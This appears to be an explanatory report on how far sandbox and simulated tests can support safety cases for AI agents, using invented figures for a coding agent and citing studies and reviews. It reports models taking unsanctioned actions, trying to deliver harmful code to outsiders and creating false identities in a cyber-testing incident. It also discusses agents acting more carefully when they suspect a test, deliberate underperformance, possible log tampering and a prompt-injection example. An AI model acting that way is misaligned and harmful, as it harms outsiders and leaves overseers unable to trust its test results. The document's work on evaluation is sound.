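The researchers in this experiment told the models that the target was real, but it was simulated. A model that recognizes the simulation has a reason to disregard the clarifications, so it is less alarming if that model continues. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis for this reason. They found relatively little such reasoning in the other models, but they could look for it only in what the models wrote.

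### Where the two sets of results disagree

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran the 100 new scenarios mentioned earlier. Four of the models appear in both their tests and Anthropic's replication.

| Model | Anthropic: at least one severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
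| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did by far the worst of the four in both sets of tests, but for the newest two models the rates differ by a factor of 30 or more. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic's category is much broader. In AISI's tests, for example, Opus 4.8 created a false identity in 27% of runs but tried to deliver harmful code in only 8%. The scenarios and auditors also differed. The tests fall far short of justifying a safety case that cites either column as the rate of dangerous behaviour.

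The original incident provides a rough real-world comparison. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). That is well below the rates in the simulations, but it doesn't prove that the simulated rates were exaggerated. Both simulations were built around the temptation to attack outsiders, whereas most of AISI's original runs went as intended. The 43 runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used.

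GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code in AISI's scenarios, but that restraint might not hold outside the tests. When GPT-5.5 gave up, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring. However, the newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were in an alignment test.

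Anthropic attributes at least some of the improvement to better training. In one experiment, it continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises that reward stopping at a legitimate limit. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is evidence that such training changes behaviour in simulations. But the training may also have made the model better at recognising simulations, and AISI says it can't tell how much of the improvement comes from each.

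### Harm understated and harm overstated

A sandbox can therefore mislead in either direction. Suppose the bank's agent takes the sandbox for a fake in a share a of its runs. Let h₁ be its rate of harmful deletions in those runs and h₂ its rate in the rest:

sandbox rate = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂

If the agent never doubts that the bank is real, and nothing else differs, the real rate is h₂. In the invented figures below, a is 80% and the real rate is always 2%.

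| When the agent thinks the setting is fake, it is | Harmful deletions in those runs (h₁) | Sandbox rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful, because someone may be watching | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Unaffected | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| More reckless, because nothing seems to be at stake | 10% | 8.4% | 2% |

The awareness rate is the same in all three rows, so we can't infer the size or direction of the error from it. Both depend on what the model believes about its situation. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between a model suspecting that someone is testing its alignment, which tends to make it careful, and suspecting that its surroundings are simulated, which may make it reckless. A model in a hacking exercise usually knows it is in some kind of test. If it thinks the test is only about hacking, it may treat everything within reach as a permitted target.

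The two errors can also cancel. Suppose the agent suspects an alignment test in 40% of sandbox runs and deletes no backups in those runs. In another 40%, it thinks its tools are fake and deletes backups 4% of the time. In the remaining 20%, it suspects nothing and deletes backups 2% of the time. The overall sandbox rate is 2%, the same as the real rate, so the developer concludes that the sandbox works. The next version suspects an alignment test in 80% of runs and nothing in the rest. Its sandbox rate falls to 0.4%, which looks like a fivefold improvement, although the agent is just as dangerous at the bank as before.

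Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss a high sandbox rate on the grounds that the agent knew nothing was real. The 2026 incidents happened on real systems that models had called simulated, and OpenAI has reported that one model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use of it. If the agent in the table's last row mistook the real bank for a simulation in 5% of jobs, the real rate would be 2.4% instead of 2%. The sandbox rate would still overstate the real rate, but the recklessness behind it would be part of the real risk.

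The developer can look for both errors by running the same jobs with different clues, some suggesting a real bank and others a test, and comparing the deletion rates. It also has to check that the clues changed what the agent believed, because otherwise an unchanged rate may only mean that the agent ignored them. With Mythos 5, Anthropic could confirm that the model's statements had changed, so its unchanged actions were informative.

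For minor deletions, the developer can also compare the agent's rate in the sandbox with its rate in real jobs at the bank, as emissions engineers did when they measured cars on the road. This comparison would expose a simple rule like Volkswagen's, but not an agent that behaves normally in small matters and changes only when it finds a rare opportunity to do serious damage.

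## The argument from sandbox results to safety, premise by premise

When an agent passes every test in a sandbox, its developer still needs an argument that it will behave as well in real use. Suppose an online shop wants a coding agent to fix bugs in its software. A serious failure would be wiping customer data or opening a security hole in the live system, and the shop will accept no more than 10 such failures per 100,000 sessions. (A session is one job, from the first instruction to the finished code. All the figures for this agent are invented.) The developer runs 100,000 simulated sessions without a serious failure, then argues as follows:

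1. The sandbox works as specified.
2. It matches real use in the features that drive the agent's behaviour.
3. The agent acts the same whether or not it takes the setting to be real.
4. The simulated sessions cover the situations that arise in real use.
5. There are enough sessions, and the graders are sensitive enough, to put an upper bound on the failure rate.
6. The result still holds for the version that the developer releases and for the way the shop uses it.

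Therefore the agent will cause a serious failure in no more than 10 of every 100,000 real sessions.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If the developer is 90% sure of each one, and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only about 53% sure that all six are true (0.9⁶).

### What happened in the test

A developer that sees a clean record has little reason to look for the fault that may have produced it. If the fake database ignores every delete command, all 100,000 sessions will look safe. The record itself can also be wrong, because a coding agent edits files and may alter the session log if it has access. Singh and colleagues treat corrupted evidence as a separate threat from escape, because a sandbox can contain an agent and still produce a false record.

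Agents scripted to fail can expose many of these faults, so the premise that the sandbox works is the easiest of the six to support. A regulator would ask how many of the scripted failures the sandbox recorded, and whether the developer prevented the agent from accessing the logs.

By the 3/n rule, 100,000 clean sessions give an upper bound of 3 failures per 100,000, below the shop's limit of 10. But suppose the sessions come from 5,000 software projects, with 20 sessions each, and results within a project are slightly correlated (ρ = 0.1). The sessions are then equivalent to about 34,500 independent ones, and the bound rises to 8.7. If the grader also misses a fifth of serious failures, the bound rises to 10.9, which is above the limit.

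The developer can solve this problem by paying for more projects and a better grader. The regulator would want to know how many separate projects there were, how often the grader missed failures, and whether the developer set the number of sessions before starting.

### Extending the result to the shop

It is harder to show that the sandbox matches real use in the features that matter, because no theory of language models specifies which features those are. Even details that look trivial can matter. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that the same model can give different outputs when it runs on different software. In a long session, one small difference can change the agent's next command and everything that follows.

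The developer doesn't need a theory if it measures the mismatch. It can run an earlier agent's real jobs in the simulator and compare how often each kind of mistake occurs there and in real use, as OpenAI did with Codex. This works only for mistakes that happen often enough to be counted. A regulator would want to see the results for each kind of mistake separately, because a good average can hide a large error in the rate of the mistake that matters.

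The developer also has to show that the agent doesn't behave better when it suspects a test. Running more sessions won't show this if the agent detects every test, as Volkswagen's cars did. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) discusses "honeypots", tests that give a model a chance to do harm when no one seems to be watching. Honeypots can reveal a problem but can't reliably rule one out.

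Recognising every test is an extreme case, though. If the agent fails to recognise one test in ten, the developer has 10,000 sessions in which it acted as it would at the shop. A clean record in those sessions gives an upper bound of 30 failures per 100,000 sessions. But the developer can't measure the one-in-ten share reliably, because a model's written output doesn't always show whether it recognised a test. The agent may also fail to recognise only the tests that offer no chance to do harm. A regulator would therefore ask for experiments that vary the clues that reveal a test and count common mistakes, and for a comparison with real sessions.

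The simulated sessions may also omit attacks that a coding agent could meet in real use, since it reads files and web pages written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in such a file, for example a comment telling the agent to send out the shop's passwords. If no simulated session contains such an attack, the clean record is no evidence that the agent would resist one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, doubt that evaluators can list every way an autonomous system might do harm, since the system may notice some that they don't.

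For ordinary work, the developer can draw its test sessions at random from the shop's real jobs instead of listing every possible situation. Common situations will then appear about as often as they do in practice. The developer can also add known attacks and limit the agent to the kinds of job it tested. This still leaves out rare situations and jobs that nobody trusted to earlier agents. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can access or do. A regulator would ask how the developer chose its sessions and, after release, how many real jobs resembled none of them.

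### When the agent changes

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and controls how much of the session the model can see. Zhu and colleagues note that some harnesses drop the oldest messages in long sessions. These might include the instruction to leave the live database alone. If the shop uses a different harness from the developer's, the test result may not apply to the shop's agent.

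A new harness can also make a model much more capable. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With a new harness from Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71% at the first attempt.

A developer can reply that it will state when the result expires. In a sample safety case from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompts and harnesses, and for some further training. Once the system exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. This suits claims about ability, which tends to grow, better than claims about behaviour, which a small update could change in either direction. For behaviour, a regulator would want the exact versions of the model, harness, tools and instructions, and a list of the changes that require new tests.

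### Allowing for an error of a factor of 21

In OpenAI's study of simulated deployments, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. If the simulator for the coding agent were equally wrong, a cautious bound would be

21 × 3 = 63 serious failures per 100,000 sessions

This is more than six times the shop's limit. At 500 sessions a day, the shop could have a serious failure about every three days. The table adds the earlier allowances for similar sessions and missed failures.

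| What the developer allows for | Upper bound per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Similar sessions, and a grader that misses a fifth of failures | 11 |
| A simulator that is too low by a factor of 21 | 63 |
| All of these | 228 |

Even 21 may not be enough, because it was the largest error among only 20 kinds of misbehaviour in one study. If serious coding failures were another kind drawn from the same group, there would be a 1 in 21 chance that their error was larger still (the matching number is a coincidence). But the 20 kinds all came from ordinary chats. A coding agent's simulator has to imitate files, programs and networks, so it can go wrong in ways that a simulated chat can't.

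No factor is large enough if the simulator can't produce the failure at all, as with the fake database that ignores delete commands.

The factor could also be too pessimistic, since the median error was only about 1.5 and OpenAI has since fixed the suspected main cause of the largest errors. The figure of 63 is based on the assumption that the coding simulator is as wrong as the chat simulator was in its worst case, so unlike the figure of 3 for the simulated sessions, it is not a 95% bound.

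The developer could bring the cautious bound back down to 10 by running 630,000 clean sessions. The arithmetic is correct, but the extra sessions would not be evidence that the true error is below 21.

### The weakest link

Singh and colleagues propose a rule for this situation. An assessor lists the kinds of evidence a claim requires and grades each as strong, moderate, weak or absent. The claim then gets the lowest of these grades. Evidence counts as absent if the assessor can't tell how good it is.

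The table applies the rule to the coding agent's six premises, with invented grades.

| Premise | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox works | Strong | It recorded every planted failure |
| It matches real use | Moderate | Common mistakes are about as frequent in both |
| The agent acts the same in both | Weak | The developer looked only at what the agent wrote |
| The sessions cover real situations | Absent | None contained a hidden instruction |
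| There are enough sessions and good graders | Moderate | The bound is close to the limit |
| The result holds after release | Moderate | The shop uses the tested version, but with its own tools |

Under this rule, the evidence doesn't support the safety claim at all, and another million sessions of the same kind wouldn't change that. Adding sessions with hidden instructions could raise the overall grade to weak, and the developer would then need better evidence about how the agent behaves when it suspects a test.

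Singh and colleagues give a similar example of agents that complete tasks in two public test environments, WebArena and ToolSandbox. These tests can provide strong records of what the agents did, but no evidence that permission controls would contain an agent with access to real accounts. The claim that such an agent is safe is therefore graded absent, while the narrower claim that it completed the tasks with its simulated tools can still be strong.

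The rule is useful because it stops a developer from making up for missing evidence by collecting more of what it already has. But the grades are judgements, and the result is not a probability. As the calculation with six 90% premises showed, an argument can be weaker than any of its premises. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that even strong grades throughout wouldn't prove a claim. They also forbid developers from leaving a premise off the list to improve the result, but someone other than the developer has to enforce this.

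### What the EU expects

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can follow to meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the code is voluntary but calls its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models. The Commission was due to begin enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

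Developers that sign the Code promise evaluations with three properties:

- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate for the test setting. A developer might show this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and a close reading of the session records.
- **External validity** means that the result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test.
- **Reproducibility** means that others can repeat the evaluation and get consistent results.

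The Code also tells developers to test the model with the same tools it will have in real use, and to minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms in tests. Together, these provisions relate to all six premises.

The Code's requirements are loosest on how well the test matches real use. A developer may show external validity by describing the test environment, how it differs from the real one and how varied it is. The coding agent's developer could list 40 differences without measuring their effects. The list would help a reviewer decide what to ask, but it wouldn't show whether the real failure rate was twice the simulated one or 21 times as high. For a high-risk medical simulation, the FDA's approach leads the manufacturer to set a limit on the error in advance and then measure the error.

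The Code also normally requires independent outside evaluators, but a developer can do without them if it looks for suitable ones and finds none, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify as similarly safe, the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, introduce new risk scenarios, or have known differences that would materially increase the risk. The developer must also allow a margin for uncertainty. This exemption saves work on minor updates, but benchmarks mostly measure ability, and an update could make an agent less careful without making it more capable. The condition about known differences helps only if the developer has looked for them.

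### What reviewers found in a DeepMind safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It used tests on simpler stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini didn't have both. This argument is about ability, so it doesn't depend on how Gemini would choose to behave, but it still requires the test results to hold in real use.

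Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe their review of the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers worked on it for about one day a week over three months, with little contact with the company. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, but they found important gaps:

- It didn't define severe harm. The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included a single incident with losses above $1 billion.
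- It didn't specify whether "the model" included tools and memory.
- It covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- It didn't state which changes in the model would make the argument invalid, even though developers are working to improve some of the abilities that it says Gemini lacks.
- It didn't rule out that Gemini had deliberately done badly in the tests.

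The reviewers also asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities on the tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. They gave no numbers, because they considered the necessary probabilities too subjective.

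The reviewers' counterexamples are less convincing. They cite two software failures to show that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million, which is less than half the $1 billion in the reviewers' own definition. Both failures were accidents, whereas DeepMind's claim concerned a model that hides what it is doing. The CrowdStrike case still shows that one change accepted through normal channels can do enormous damage, and a coding agent makes many such changes.

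The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a product release, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or intended it only as research. They acknowledged that the gaps are typical of the field. If the safety case was only research, some of their criticisms are too harsh, but the difference between moderate and weak support would matter to anyone who used the tests to justify a release.

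### Evidence from before the test

The reviewers conclude that behavioural tests alone can't justify a high-stakes release, and also want evidence about how the developer works. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from safety engineering, broaden this criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They object that safety cases for advanced AI are mostly about the moment of release, whereas in older industries a safety case begins with the design and continues until the product goes out of service. Aircraft engineers, they write, rely on decisions made throughout a plane's development to reduce the danger, and don't call it safe merely because it didn't crash in tests.

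The comparison with aircraft is only partly right, because engineers can calculate much of an engine's behaviour from its design and nobody can do this for a language model. Evidence from training can still help, especially in checking the premise that the agent acts the same in tests and in real use. For example, Anthropic found training episodes in which Mythos 5 excused reckless behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. A developer that finds such episodes has a reason to distrust a clean record in later sandbox tests.

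Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template for arguing that a model can't carry out new kinds of cyberattack, because the template puts evidence directly beneath a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. A developer that reports 100,000 clean sessions and concludes that its agent is safe leaves out the same step.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose making that step compulsory. Developers would have to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and stop development if independent experts found the justifications inadequate. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. They think developers may be able to justify their assumptions about human misuse, since evaluators can try to find everything an attacker would. They see no way at present to justify the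 assumptions about an AI system acting on its own.

### Who can check

The developer writes the argument and also holds most of the evidence. An outsider would need something different to check each premise.

| To check that ... | An outsider needs |
|---|---|
| the sandbox works | a copy of the sandbox, or permission to run scripted agents in it |
| it matches real use | records of real sessions, or someone trusted to compare them |
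| the agent acts the same in both | the agent's reasoning, and the ability to change the clues and run it again |
| the sessions cover real situations | a description of what users ask the agent to do |
| there are enough sessions and good graders | the stored session records and the grader's instructions |
| the result holds after release | a history of every change to the model and harness |

Sending the model prompts and reading its answers, the most basic form of access, isn't enough for any of these. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't use evidence from real conversations, because user privacy prevents developers from sharing them. In a report on auditing, Brundage and co-authors (2026) conclude that outsiders can't reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. They say AI gets less rigorous scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts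 or food.

Access to a model's reasoning may matter less for some checks than for others. OpenAI's forecasts from public chats were only slightly worse on average when the graders couldn't see the reasoning, but those forecasts covered common kinds of misbehaviour. An outsider would need the reasoning much more to find out whether a coding agent held back because it suspected a test, and even the reasoning might not reveal the answer.

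The EU's Code partly addresses access by saying that evaluators should get, where appropriate, the model's reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. It gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months to review a written argument, so four people working full time would need all 20 days for a similar review and have no time to run tests.

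More access also creates more opportunities for theft or leaks. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, has drawn up a matrix of the risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access. Developers can reduce some of these risks by having evaluators work on the company's computers. For records of real sessions, the developer could let an auditor run the comparison and publish only the rates. The auditor would still have to check that the developer hadn't left any sessions out.

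### Useful evidence or false authority

Some people would object that standards like these block useful evidence. No developer can currently support all six premises for a coding agent, so a regulator that insisted on them would have to reject every sandbox result and might then rely on something worse. OpenAI's simulation was sometimes badly wrong, but it predicted the direction of large changes better than the company's older test did. Developers might also spend their time on paperwork. Feakins and colleagues report that the researcher Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

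The opposite worry is that such standards lend authority to weak evidence. A bound of 3 failures per 100,000 sessions sounds more scientific than "we ran 100,000 sessions and saw no failures", but both describe the same evidence. A regulator who receives the bound in a signed report with six headings may stop asking questions. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what a company has already decided. Barnett and Thiergart likewise warn that evaluations can create a false sense of security.

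Much of the conflict disappears if regulators treat warnings and reassurances differently. If the coding agent wipes the fake database in three simulated sessions, the developer has good reason to investigate, however crude the sandbox is. It may find that the agent was reckless only because the database looked fake. But it doesn't need to support all six premises before investigating, as it would before using a clean record as the main reason for a release. The FDA similarly expects more proof when a simulation has more influence on a decision.

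Reassuring results can still carry false authority. The danger is greatest for rare, severe failures, because real use may not expose a mistake for years. Barnett and Thiergart's list of assumptions would help, particularly if the developer also had to publish how the bound changes when an assumption is wrong. The shop would then see bounds of 63 and 228 next to the 3, and could decide to keep the agent away from the live system until it had better evidence.
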